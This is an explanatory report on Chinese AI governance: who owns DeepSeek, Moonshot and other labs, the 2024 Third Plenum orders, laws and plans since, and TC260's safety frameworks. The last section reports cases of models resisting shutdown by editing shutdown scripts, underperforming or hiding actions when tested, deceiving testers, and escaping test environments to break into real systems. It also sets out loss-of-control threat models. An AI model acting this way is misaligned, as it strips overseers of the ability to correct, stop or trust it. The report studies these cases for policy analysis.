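# AI safety and social stability as motives for tighter Chinese state control of AI labs

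## What would tighter state control of Chinese AI labs mean?

A small number of companies, most of them private, make China's most capable AI models. The Chinese Communist Party and the government it runs already regulate what these companies offer to the public, and state bodies own small stakes in several of them. Tighter control could be as modest as requiring one more filing or as drastic as deciding what a lab trains and who runs it. Officials might tighten control because they fear that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe or escape human control, or because they fear that it will spread information the party cannot manage, upset society and weaken the party's rule. Competition with the United States and the wish for economic growth could lead to many of the same measures, so the effect of these two fears is hard to isolate.

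### The labs and their owners

A frontier lab is a company or institute that builds models near the leading edge of capability. The best known in China is DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, which grew out of a hedge fund owned by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Chinese leaders regained confidence in the country's AI with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025. A later model, V4, came out in April 2026. The company said it was only slightly behind Google's Gemini-Pro-3.1 on tests of world knowledge, according to The Star's *China's top AI players* (2026).

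DeepSeek competes with four other independent start-ups: Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which many people still call Zhipu. Established internet companies also have frontier models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, is listed in New York and Hong Kong. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, is still privately held.

Finding out who owns the five independents takes some digging. For WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), analysts at a firm that traces Chinese corporate records followed each share register back to the ultimate owners, as of August 2026:

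| Lab | Who controls it | State share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Hangzhou | Liang Wenfeng, with an 81.6% economic interest and nearly all the votes | 0.28%, through a national AI fund |
| Moonshot AI, Beijing | Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% | 18.1%, all of it through funds and partnerships |
| MiniMax, Shanghai | Yan Junjie, with 22.7% of the shares but 72.1% of the votes when it listed | No figure |
| Z.AI (Zhipu), Beijing | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University |
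| StepFun, Shanghai | Founder Jiang Daxin is chief executive; the share register was being rebuilt | Shanghai state investors and others; percentages not yet filed |

DeepSeek's ownership has since changed. After a second funding round in the autumn, an investment vehicle for the new investors held 17.3% of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The round diluted Liang's stake, which is still by far the largest.

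WireScreen found that Tencent has invested in all five companies and Alibaba in three, although both platforms build competing models. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2026) points out in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* that some of Alibaba's investments came partly as credits for its cloud service, which ties the start-ups to Alibaba's machines. This dependence probably gives officials who have power over Alibaba indirect power over the start-ups too.

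Some Chinese AI labs already belong to the state. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025). It would be new, however, for a company like DeepSeek or Moonshot to become a state-run lab.

### Who gives the orders

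The party is at the top of the system. Its Central Committee, about two hundred senior officials with full votes, meets roughly once a year in a session called a plenum and issues decisions that set the direction for the whole government. The Politburo, some two dozen leaders drawn from that committee, handles policy between plenums. It also holds study sessions, where an expert lectures and the party leader, Xi Jinping, tells colleagues what to take from the lecture. Johnson recounts that Xi devoted two of these sessions to AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. Party documents tend to be short on detail, and several ministries can spend years carrying out a single line.

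The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator that AI companies deal with most often. It is a government agency and also the office of a party commission that Xi chairs. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the CAC began with online content and expanded into cybersecurity, data and algorithms during the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022. Under the CAC's guidance, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turns broad rules into technical requirements that companies can test against. TC260 also writes the official AI safety frameworks, which cover catastrophic risks among many others.

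Two other bodies focus mainly on growth. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants AI in factories. At a meeting in June 2025, its officials called for more computing infrastructure and coordinated planning of general and industry-specific models, though they also asked for tools to detect deepfakes. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, was the second to sign the government's 2023 rules on generative AI, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. The Carnegie Endowment treats the signing order as a measure of influence, and links the NDRC's rise to a final text much softer than the CAC's first draft.

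The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service. It does not license chatbots, but it becomes involved when officials start to treat a lab's people and know-how as secrets a foreign power might steal.

With this many agencies involved, what "Beijing wants" is often a compromise between them. The CAC can want tighter rules while the NDRC wants looser ones, and a measure that looks like a shift in Beijing's position may only mean that a different agency drafted it.

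### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The everyday Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both safety from accidents and security against attack, which English speakers usually distinguish. Officials also use it for the security of party rule.

In July 2024 the Central Committee told the government to build an AI *anquan* supervision system (建立人工智能安全监管制度). *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The Carnegie Endowment translates the order as "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which suggests inspectors who check whether a model could help build a weapon or resist being switched off. "Security" would be an equally correct translation, and it suggests more of what the CAC already does, which is to guard networks, data and what people see online. Some foreign observers read the order as being about safety and waited for a government safety institute, but months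 passed without a clear sign of one.

Translators often render the same Chinese word as either "safety" or "security" without comment. In The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, one official slogan appears as "coordinating development and security" and another as "safe, reliable, controllable". Johnson takes the second slogan to mean AI that fits the party's priorities for internal security and for political and military integration. An engineer could take it to mean a machine that works properly. Both readings are reasonable, and the slogan alone doesn't show which one officials intended.

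People who want fewer rules can also appeal to *anquan*. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the 2023 rules with a phrase common in party circles: failing to develop is the greatest threat to *anquan*. On that view, a weak AI industry is a danger, and a regulator who slows the industry down makes China less secure.

The date and the speaker are often better guides to what AI *anquan* means than the word itself. Before late 2022, Chinese discussions of AI *anquan* were largely about content. Since then, a growing number of senior scientists with government ties have used the term for catastrophic risks such as loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it.

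### Five steps of control

"Tighter control" covers very different measures. It helps to sort them by how much of a lab's own judgement the state replaces, and to say what an outsider could look for as a sign of each.

1. Rules and reporting. The state tells a lab what to disclose and label, and leaves the rest to the company. The sign is an entry in the CAC's algorithm registry, which companies must join if their AI tools could significantly affect the public. The registry is open to anyone, and it lists DeepSeek and Moonshot next to state laboratories, state media and government agencies, as Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* describes.

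2. Permission before release. The lab may build what it likes but has to wait for the regulator before the public can use it. The sign is a finished chatbot that sits on the shelf until officials pass it. China's filing procedure for generative AI works roughly this way, and 238 services went through it in 2024, against 64 the year before. It applies to services for the public, so a model that a lab trains and uses only in-house falls outside it. That gap matters little for censorship and quite a lot for loss of control.

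3. A say over computing power, staff and exports. Here officials reach past the product to the things a lab needs in order to make it. The sign is a researcher who has to hand in a passport, as some DeepSeek employees reportedly did by mid-2025. Computing power offers a quieter hold. State-owned companies are investing in large computing platforms at official urging, and whoever allocates scarce chips can favour one lab over another. On exports, the thing to watch for is a lab that needs official consent before it sells its technology, or itself, to foreigners.

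4. A place inside the company, through state shares, party cells or board seats. The sign is a director whom a state body has chosen. State entities took such seats at some technology companies during the 2020–22 crackdown. A party cell is a group of party members within a workplace, and the party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three members work. In some companies the cell organises outings and in others managers listen to it, so its mere existence tells an outsider little. Few of the industry's leading figures are party members themselves. WireScreen, working from a list of 52 people who led Chinese AI in early 2025, counted seven, and all but one of those were officials or laboratory directors.

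5. Absorption. The lab's ownership or its main decisions pass to the state, openly or in effect. The sign is that officials, and no longer the founder, pick the chief executive or decide which model to train next and who may use it. The ownership records of 2026 show nothing of the kind at DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, where the founders still hold control.

The essay in The Cairo Review describes what China does now as "state steering" rather than "nationalization". State steering means directing private firms through rules, approvals, finance, computing power and party channels, without taking ownership of them. It covers the first four steps. A minority stake still counts as steering as long as the company's own people make the main decisions. The essay argues that a government with so many tools has little need to seize anything, and could make a private lab work as a national asset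 "without changing the nameplate on the door".

That last possibility is hard to classify as either steering or absorption, because the two overlap in practice. If officials must approve a lab's staff, chips and releases, its founder may have little left to decide even if the lab is fully private. The steps also need not come in order, since the state can take employees' passports before it owns any shares in the lab.

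### Why ownership is a poor measure

DeepSeek is the clearest case of state control without state ownership. In 2025, employees were reportedly giving up their passports and provincial officials were reportedly screening would-be investors, yet the company took no money from outside investors until June 2026. The Carnegie Endowment relays these claims with the caution that they are press reports, but even if only half of them are right, the state had some control over DeepSeek that a measure based on ownership would have missed.

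State investment then grew without bringing more votes, so the measure failed in the other direction. State investors supplied about 27% of DeepSeek's second round, against 2% of its first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reported that investors in the second round got no votes. The only outside investor with a vote from the first round was the national AI fund, whose 0.28% stake was too small to outvote anybody. If that stake matters, it is more likely as a channel for information and expectations than as a source of voting power.

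Moonshot's shareholder register can mislead in a different way. None of the thirteen direct shareholders in its Beijing company is a government body, but WireScreen found eighteen government bodies that hold a combined 18.1% indirectly. These stakes probably don't amount to hidden state control. The largest belongs to the national pension fund, which holds 7.4% through a partnership and is probably investing for the returns. The smallest include a district office's 0.1%.

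The records also have gaps. Several of these companies were set up with a parent company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, that files nothing in China, so Chinese filings cover only the operating business. Voting power can also differ from share ownership, as it does at MiniMax.

One argument is that even a small state stake has a real effect. Zhang compares the Chinese government to the operator of a digital platform, which draws companies in with money, sets the rules among them and makes it hard to leave. On this account, the national AI fund invests in DeepSeek so that the lab will fit its models to Chinese chips, which in turn creates demand for those chips. That is plausible, and DeepSeek did adapt its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend processors. But its work with Huawei began before the fund's money arrived, so the stake cannot have started it. An analyst told China Daily that state-backed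 investors also increasingly offer access to computing power and data along with capital.

Writing about the United States, Zhang also observes that a government that owns part of a lab has a reason to go easy on it, because a fine or a ban would cost the government money. If Chinese officials have the same incentive, a larger state share could leave the regulator less free to act.

Better evidence of state control is that officials can make a lab act against its wishes, for example by withholding a model, keeping a researcher in China, giving up a foreign investor or replacing its head.

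### Motives, levers and pretexts

A motive is officials' reason for acting, and a lever is the tool they use to act. A pretext is a reason they give in public to hide their real one. People who argue about Chinese AI policy often confuse the three, usually by treating a lever as evidence of the motive they had already assumed.

The passport restrictions, for example, control where staff may travel, reportedly because these employees know things that could count as state secrets. The underlying motive may well be rivalry with the United States, since keeping engineers at home keeps their knowledge from American competitors. Fear of runaway AI seems a less likely motive, because stopping a model's makers from flying abroad doesn't make the model easier to switch off. That fear would more likely lead to tests of the model itself or limits on how it runs.

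Regulatory tools also outlast the motives that produced them, so a tool's origin in censorship is weak evidence of how officials will use it next. The CAC created its registration system for the algorithms that pick people's news and videos because personalised feeds were crowding out the stories that the party wanted everyone to see. It later adapted the system for generative AI. Officials who came to fear an AI catastrophe could adapt it again without having to build a new procedure.

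Pretexts are harder to prove, and they are easy to see where there are none because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An official who defends a censorship rule in the name of *anquan* may sincerely mean security, even if a foreign listener takes the word to mean accident prevention. According to the essay in The Cairo Review, American talk of AI safety can also look to Beijing like a pretext for denying China the technology when it is combined with talk of keeping a lead over China.

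Five motives are in play:

- Catastrophic risk is the fear of very large harm, for example from AI-aided weapons, AI-driven cyberattacks or systems that people can no longer stop.
- Political security is the party's term for the safety of its own rule, the political system and the official ideology, which a chatbot could undermine by answering the wrong question truthfully.
- Social stability means the absence of unrest, panic and organised discontent, and AI could disturb it through lost jobs, fraud or rumours even if nobody ever mentioned the party.
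- Rivalry with the United States gives officials a reason to guard know-how and direct resources, and Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a way to take the lead in global technological competition.
- Growth mostly argues for leaving labs alone, though it can also justify state direction when officials want AI in every factory and clinic.

The Carnegie Endowment argues that the party loosens control when it feels technologically behind and reasserts it when it feels strong, which would explain a tightening without any new fear about AI. This fits the record fairly well. The crackdown of 2020–22 came when many in the party thought China had caught up in AI and the economy could withstand the damage. The softer rules of 2023 came after ChatGPT had shown that China was still behind and growth had slumped. But so few shifts are weak evidence for a general rule. Since R1, China has also had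 strong labs but a weak economy, so the pattern no longer clearly predicts what officials will do next.

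## What did the 2024 Third Plenum order, and what has followed?

Each Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party sits for about five years and numbers its plenums. The third usually deals with economic reform, according to the China Studies Centre's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee*, the record of a University of Sydney roundtable. The best known, in 1978, began "Reform and Opening Up", China's turn towards markets and foreign trade. The current committee held its Third Plenum from 15 to 18 July 2024 and adopted a long Decision on reform, which the party published three days later. Two sentences of the Decision are orders about managing AI and making it safe.

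### How much weight a Decision carries

A plenum Decision is an order from the party to the people who write and apply China's laws. It is not a law, so no regulator can fine a lab for breaking it, but officials take it seriously. The day after the plenum closed, the party group in the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the body that passes most national laws, met to study the text. The group then told the legislature's staff to start on its tasks, as NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) recounts.

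The Decision contains some 300 reform measures in about fifty pages, so few get more than a sentence or two. Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* describes the document as aspirational, a statement of priorities without specific targets. The party did set a deadline of 2029, the eightieth anniversary of the People's Republic, for completing the measures, so an AI *anquan* system that is half built in late 2026 is not yet overdue.

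The Third Plenum decision names seven laws for the legislature to pass or amend, including a law to promote private business and an environmental code, but none is an AI law. For AI it calls instead for a "system" (制度), which ministries can put together from rules and standards without waiting for a statute. Shen Chunyao, who heads the legislature's legal affairs commission, explained after the plenum that where practical experience is thin, the legislature can authorise trials first and write the law later. AI is an obvious candidate for that approach.

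### One order under culture, another under national security

Bit Wise counted four mentions of AI in the Decision. One is in a list of strategic industries to promote, and another is in a list of fields for cooperation with Belt and Road countries. The other two are the orders about control, which are in other chapters, eleven paragraphs apart.

The order on generative AI is in paragraph 40, in the chapter on culture. In the official English text, the party promises to "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence" (完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制). The rest of the paragraph is about managing the media and online public opinion together, governing cyberspace by law and protecting minors online. The surrounding paragraphs cover ideological work, cultural services and the way China presents itself abroad. This placement suggests that the party sees generative AI as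 a new kind of media and is concerned with what it shows the public. The order also covers growth, with "developing" placed before "managing".

The order on AI *anquan* is in paragraph 51, in the chapter on national security, where the party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" (建立人工智能安全监管制度). The paragraph first covers emergencies and disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biological hazards and cybersecurity. Most of these can hurt people regardless of their views of the party, so rules against dangerous AI would fit well alongside them.

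This is decent evidence that the leadership saw two separate problems, since the culture chapter would have been enough to address worries about what chatbots tell people. The party also wanted to "improve" (完善) the mechanism for generative AI, which already existed because the CAC and other agencies had issued rules in 2023. It wanted to "establish" (建立) the system for AI *anquan*, which suggests that the drafters did not think the existing rules provided one. Xi had reportedly told them to leave out measures that were already under way, although NPC Observer found that they did not always do so.

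The layout proves little beyond that. Paragraph 51 doesn't mention weapons, loss of control or frontier labs, and its wording would also cover a self-driving car that brakes too late. The AI clause shares its sentence with cybersecurity, which is the CAC's field. The next paragraph covers neighbourhood governance, public complaints and organised crime, so a reader who expects a fear of unrest could read it into the placement. But paragraph 51 was also a natural place for the AI clause because it already listed several kinds of *anquan*.

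The English wording is not decisive either. The party's Institute of Party History and Literature produced the official translation, *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024). Its translators chose "safety" for AI and "security" for computer networks, and they used both words, "biosafety and biosecurity", for biological hazards. Their choice is some evidence of what the order meant, because they work for the party, but they did not write the order.

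Foreign specialists noticed the sentence at once. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the clearest sign yet that top leaders were concerned about AI safety and meant to act on it. A month later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that "major open questions" remained about what exactly China was worried about and what it intended to do. Both judgements still look right.

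### How party and state scholars explained it

After a plenum, party publishers release study guides so that officials across the country interpret the text the same way. CSIS, an American think tank, has translated excerpts from one of these guides under the title *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Two publishing houses compiled the original, one belonging to the party's Propaganda Department and the other to its Organization Department, which manages officials' careers.

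In its answer on supply chains, the guide defines their *anquan* partly as the ability to keep working under foreign "blockades and suppression", and it describes the United States and other Western countries as trying to contain China. It also calls for key links in the chain to be "independently controllable", meaning that China can make the parts itself. By that standard, a lab that switched from American to Chinese chips would become more secure and more controllable, even though its models would be no easier to stop. A promise of "controllable" AI may therefore reflect rivalry as much as fear of the technology.

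The guide's answer on productivity treats AI as a source of growth, listing it with quantum technology and biotechnology among the inventions that will raise output. Its two warnings are against abandoning traditional industries and against rushing in and creating bubbles, and neither is about AI being dangerous.

Some scholars in state institutions saw no conflict between the safety order and growth. In *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, Zhang and Li (2025) called the new system both a necessary answer to AI's risks and a first step toward removing institutional constraints and releasing new growth. They wanted government agencies to lead, with help from markets and communities. Both work at the Institute of Industrial Economics of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, so their interest in growth is to be expected. Their article shows how an official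 could sincerely carry out the safety order and still judge the result by how much industry it produced.

### What the government has built since

The first visible response came quickly, in September 2024, when TC260 published the first version of its AI safety framework. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, linked the framework to the plenum's order and described it as a roadmap or even a wishlist, without the force of law. In April 2025 the Politburo spoke of monitoring the technology, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. The newsletter AI Safety in China judged this much more specific than the plenum's phrase.

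China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from January 2026, and added an article on AI. Under that article, the state is to support research, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the AI clauses a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI in an interview with Legal Daily, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026).

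"Legal basis" is a fair description of the new article. It assigns tasks to the state but sets no new test for labs to pass and no limit on what they may train. Labs are still bound by the law's other duties on networks and data. The CAC probably benefits most, because it can now cite a statute when it issues AI rules. Someone still has to write rules that turn "strengthen safety supervision" into specific requirements for labs.

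The **15th Five-Year Plan** sets the government's goals for 2026 to 2030. According to iFeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), it calls on officials to explore new kinds of regulation, including sandboxes and "trigger-based" regulation. In a sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, with some of the usual rules relaxed. Under trigger-based regulation, officials intervene only when a sign of danger appears.

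The plan directs ministries and local governments, so it does not bind labs, and "explore" is a mild instruction even for a ministry. Whichever agency runs a sandbox gains the power to decide who may enter it and on what terms. The main gap is whether regulators would act when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability or wait until the model has done harm. This choice matters more than anything else in the scheme for a model that could help someone break into a power grid, though it hardly matters for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

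Sandboxes and triggers also tend to leave companies alone. They look more like the work of planners who fear slowing the industry. A government that mainly feared a sudden catastrophe would probably have started with checks before release.

**The general AI law.** China has talked about one for years. The State Council, which is China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no law followed. Officials then promised to speed up four times in 2026 alone:

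- In March the justice minister, He Rong, said that the government would step up research on AI legislation during the year.
- On 11 May the State Council published its plan for 2026, which called for faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.
- On 31 July a spokesman for the NDRC promised to speed up the AI law, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported.
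- On 3 November another NDRC official promised it again.

The day after that last promise, China still had no general AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

The legislature's own plan for 2026, also published on 11 May, was more cautious. It listed AI among the preparatory projects, which agencies should research and draft before the legislature decides whether to take them up. The two plans are compatible, since the cabinet wants to show progress and the legislature has not promised to pass anything.

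Zhi defended the slow pace, arguing that China should first pass small, specific rules for urgent problems and write a general law once officials understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work. He warned that a general law written too early would be full of empty principles. The English excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) also argue for dealing with particular sectors first. This is reasonable for most uses of AI, because hospitals and banks have different problems. The argument is weaker for frontier labs, because their most capable models are general-purpose, and if one became dangerous, the danger would not be confined to a single sector.

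The eventual law may not be mainly about safety. Zhi wants it to give innovation a prominent place and allow for trial and error, and he thinks the most serious shortage of rules is in the trade and use of data. His fellow interviewee Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, thinks the law should above all set out who decides which questions, and by what procedure. Until that is settled, nobody can say whether a general law would strengthen the CAC, the NDRC or some new body. The NDRC has made two of the promises above, which may mean that it has a large say in the draft. If so, the law will probably be milder than anything the CAC would write alone, judging by the 2023 rules on generative AI.

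On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised to speed up the law. He said the government would also create safety standards and ethical rules covering the full life cycle of AI, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. According to iFeng, he also said that developers and operators should manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities themselves. In return, companies would get transition periods, guidance and sandboxes for particular sectors.

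"Full life cycle" may prove to be the most important phrase, because a model's life cycle begins with training and includes whatever a lab does with the model before release, or without ever releasing it. Standards that covered those stages would apply to the in-house models that the filing procedure misses. But Wang was describing an intention. The announcement does not bind any lab, or specify which agency would inspect a model in training or what would happen to a lab that failed inspection.

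Of all these steps, Wang's remarks come closest to expressing a fear of catastrophe. According to Sina Finance's report of the briefing, he mentioned several AI *anquan* incidents around the world during the year and said that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone. He named no cases, but iFeng supplied two. An OpenAI model had broken into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic had found that its Claude models got into other organisations' systems on three occasions. Both cases involve AI systems doing things nobody wanted, and neither concerns censorship. However, iFeng chose these examples, and its article is close to advertising for Chinese policy.

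Other motives were evident at the same briefing. The NDRC had called it to present progress on new sources of growth. Wang boasted that a Chinese model had helped to deal with an international incident. He also promised to monitor AI's effect on jobs and support workers it harms, which is a matter of social stability.

### What a regulator could enforce today

Zhi said in July 2026 that China had already built the beginnings of a risk-control system covering every stage of AI. Two months later, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). Chen's ministry benefits from sounding alarmed, but the legal record is closer to his view than to Zhi's.

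The rules that labs must obey are mostly ministry-level ones on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, and the main ones predate the plenum. They satisfy the order in the culture chapter fairly well, since it required only improvement. Even Zhi wants the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment moved into higher-ranking law, to give them more authority and make them work better.

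Rules can also go unenforced. In November 2022, the CAC issued rules requiring watermarks on AI-generated video. Nearly two years later, the China Media Project found that some large companies were removing the watermarks for paying subscribers and that officials seemed to tolerate it.

Much less of the order in the national security chapter has become enforceable. It is backed by an article in the Cybersecurity Law that sets tasks for the state, and otherwise mainly by advisory frameworks, a plan to explore new methods and a promise of standards. If officials decided that an unreleased model at DeepSeek or Moonshot was too dangerous to keep running, little in China's AI rules would require them to stop it or set out how to do so. They would have to use one of the many other powers they have.

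## What catastrophic risks do China's official AI safety frameworks describe, and what do they ask of developers?

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version lists the dangers of AI, pairs them with technical remedies and gives advice to developers and users. The frameworks run to dozens of pages, while the Third Plenum covered AI *anquan* in only part of one sentence, so the frameworks are a much better guide to what Chinese experts think could go wrong and how much of the safety work those experts would leave to the labs.

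Some of the companies concerned helped TC260 with the frameworks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that version 2.0 thanks Alibaba and Huawei as contributors, along with government-linked institutes and universities. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in two bodies that belong to the CAC, as well as research institutes and companies, according to the release notice in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, the state news agency's website, 2026). The text is therefore probably acceptable to industry.

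Sheehan and Singer concluded that the frameworks were mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later, and the first version had already led to new Chinese standards. Version 3.0 came out at the same domestic event a year later. The frameworks can also be read as diplomacy, because TC260 publishes an English translation with the Chinese text and presented the first version as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

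### Three classes of risk, five grades

In 2024 TC260 sorted the risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as tampered training data or a model that invents facts. Application risks come from what people do with AI, such as fraud or hacking. In 2025 the committee added derivative risks, the wider effects of using AI on a large scale. Examples include lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and harm to education, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards.

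The classes give a rough idea of who ought to act. A developer can repair an inherent flaw and a service provider can block some kinds of misuse, but no single company causes a derivative risk such as mass unemployment. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps all three classes and spreads loss of control across them. It mentions AI escaping human control as an extreme derivative risk, and lists behaviour that could lead to this, such as a model taking unauthorised system permissions, among models' inherent flaws.

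Version 2.0 also introduced five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. An AI's level depends on what it is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scheme into a formal standard. Version 3.0 uses the same three factors and calls for measures that match the risk level.

This scheme suits a hospital chatbot better than a frontier model. If a lab keeps a model to itself, the model has no public users and perhaps no fixed purpose, so only one of the three factors, its intelligence, is likely to raise its grade. The planned standard has the same bias, since its title, as SESEC gives it, refers to grading AI *applications*. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme high-level and a bit bureaucratic, and noted that TC260 wants each sector's regulator to adapt it. A frontier lab has no sector regulator in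 that sense.

### How the loss-of-control passage changed

TC260 has warned about loss of control in all three versions, but it has moved the warning and rewritten it each time.

| Version | Where loss of control comes in | What TC260 describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | The last risk on the list, under ethics | A future AI that gathers outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to take control from people |
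| 2.0, September 2025 | A new governing principle, and the top of an appendix on trustworthy AI | A sudden leap in intelligence, with a call for people to keep the final decision |
| 3.0, September 2026 | The preface, a governing principle and the list of flaws in models | AI that keeps improving itself, and models that deceive their testers and refuse instructions |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warns that AI could slip out of control, directly after a paragraph on changing attitudes to jobs, fertility and education. A table in the framework matches every risk to its remedies. The only technical remedy listed for loss of control is emergency controls on systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety. Those controls could help if an AI were running part of the power grid, but they would do nothing about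 a model that copied itself from a lab's own servers, which is closer to the risk the framework describes.

TC260 proposed better remedies in Version 2.0. It wanted a human control system at the critical stages of an AI system, and it suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker cuts the system off when something goes wrong, and one-click control lets a person do the same. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. He wrote in a Chinese explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

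Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described the change in terms closer to the party's own. He wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that version 2.0 was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. China Daily (2025) reported that he called the new focus on human control a "major leap". The CAC's publication of all three aims together is useful evidence that fear of catastrophe and fear for stability don't divide the bureaucracy into rival camps, although one researcher's commentary is limited evidence.

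The biggest change came in 2026 with version 3.0. In its preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then do the same. The committee asks whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond what people can foresee and control. Its answer is mild, saying only that the question needs attention and vigilance.

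The list of flaws in models is more concrete. TC260 writes that a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around security measures, deceive the people who test it, hide what it can do and refuse a user's instructions. A boxed note gives cases from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on with the task.
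- Some models noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some models, trying to raise their test scores, used weaknesses in the test environment to get out of it and broke into real systems outside.

TC260 names no company. The last case resembles the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test.

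In 2024, TC260 described the danger as a self-aware machine at some time in the future, and classed it as an ethical risk that no one in particular was responsible for addressing. By 2026, the danger includes things that models have already done, which TC260 lists with hallucination and weak safety training as product defects, and these are plainly the developer's responsibility. TC260's concern also no longer depends on whether a machine can be self-aware, since a model can disable a shutdown script without being conscious.

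A smaller edit, to the principle about which risks call for timely action, supports the same conclusion. The 2024 version lists threats to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals, and the 2026 version adds threats to human survival and development. In the same chapter, TC260 calls for research into shared international norms on catastrophic AI risks, so it means catastrophe in the ordinary sense. It still describes innovation as the first priority.

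### Weapons and cyberattacks

TC260 was already warning in 2024 that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It proposed that developers keep sensitive data on these weapons out of the training set and that companies get better at tracing what their systems are ultimately used for.

In version 2.0, TC260 wrote of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" concerning these weapons. The phrase refers to people losing control of dangerous knowledge, which can happen without an AI disobeying anyone. The committee named extremist groups and terrorists among those who might obtain this knowledge. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

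TC260's proposed remedies did not cover all the risks it described. As in 2024, it told developers to exclude sensitive training data. But it also said that terrorists might get the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, where a model looks up documents while it answers. Excluding sensitive data from training does little to stop a model from explaining a document it has just looked up. To prevent this, a lab would have to control what the model can search or teach it to refuse.

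Open models are harder to control. Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so that anyone can download and change them. In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 warned that this would make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. Its answer was to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to those built on it, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Version 3.0 adds that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot repair every copy afterwards. This is accurate, and it is a serious problem for any plan that relies on switches, because a lab cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

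Coverage of cyberattacks has grown the most since 2024. Version 1.0 had one paragraph on AI as a hacker's tool and mentioned cyber weapons elsewhere. Version 3.0 describes three risks. The first is that AI lets attackers carry out complicated attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. The second is that AI makes older defences fail, because they look for fixed patterns. The third is that an AI system with a legitimate task may attack another system without being told to, in order to finish the task, which in severe cases could cause a widespread incident without warning.

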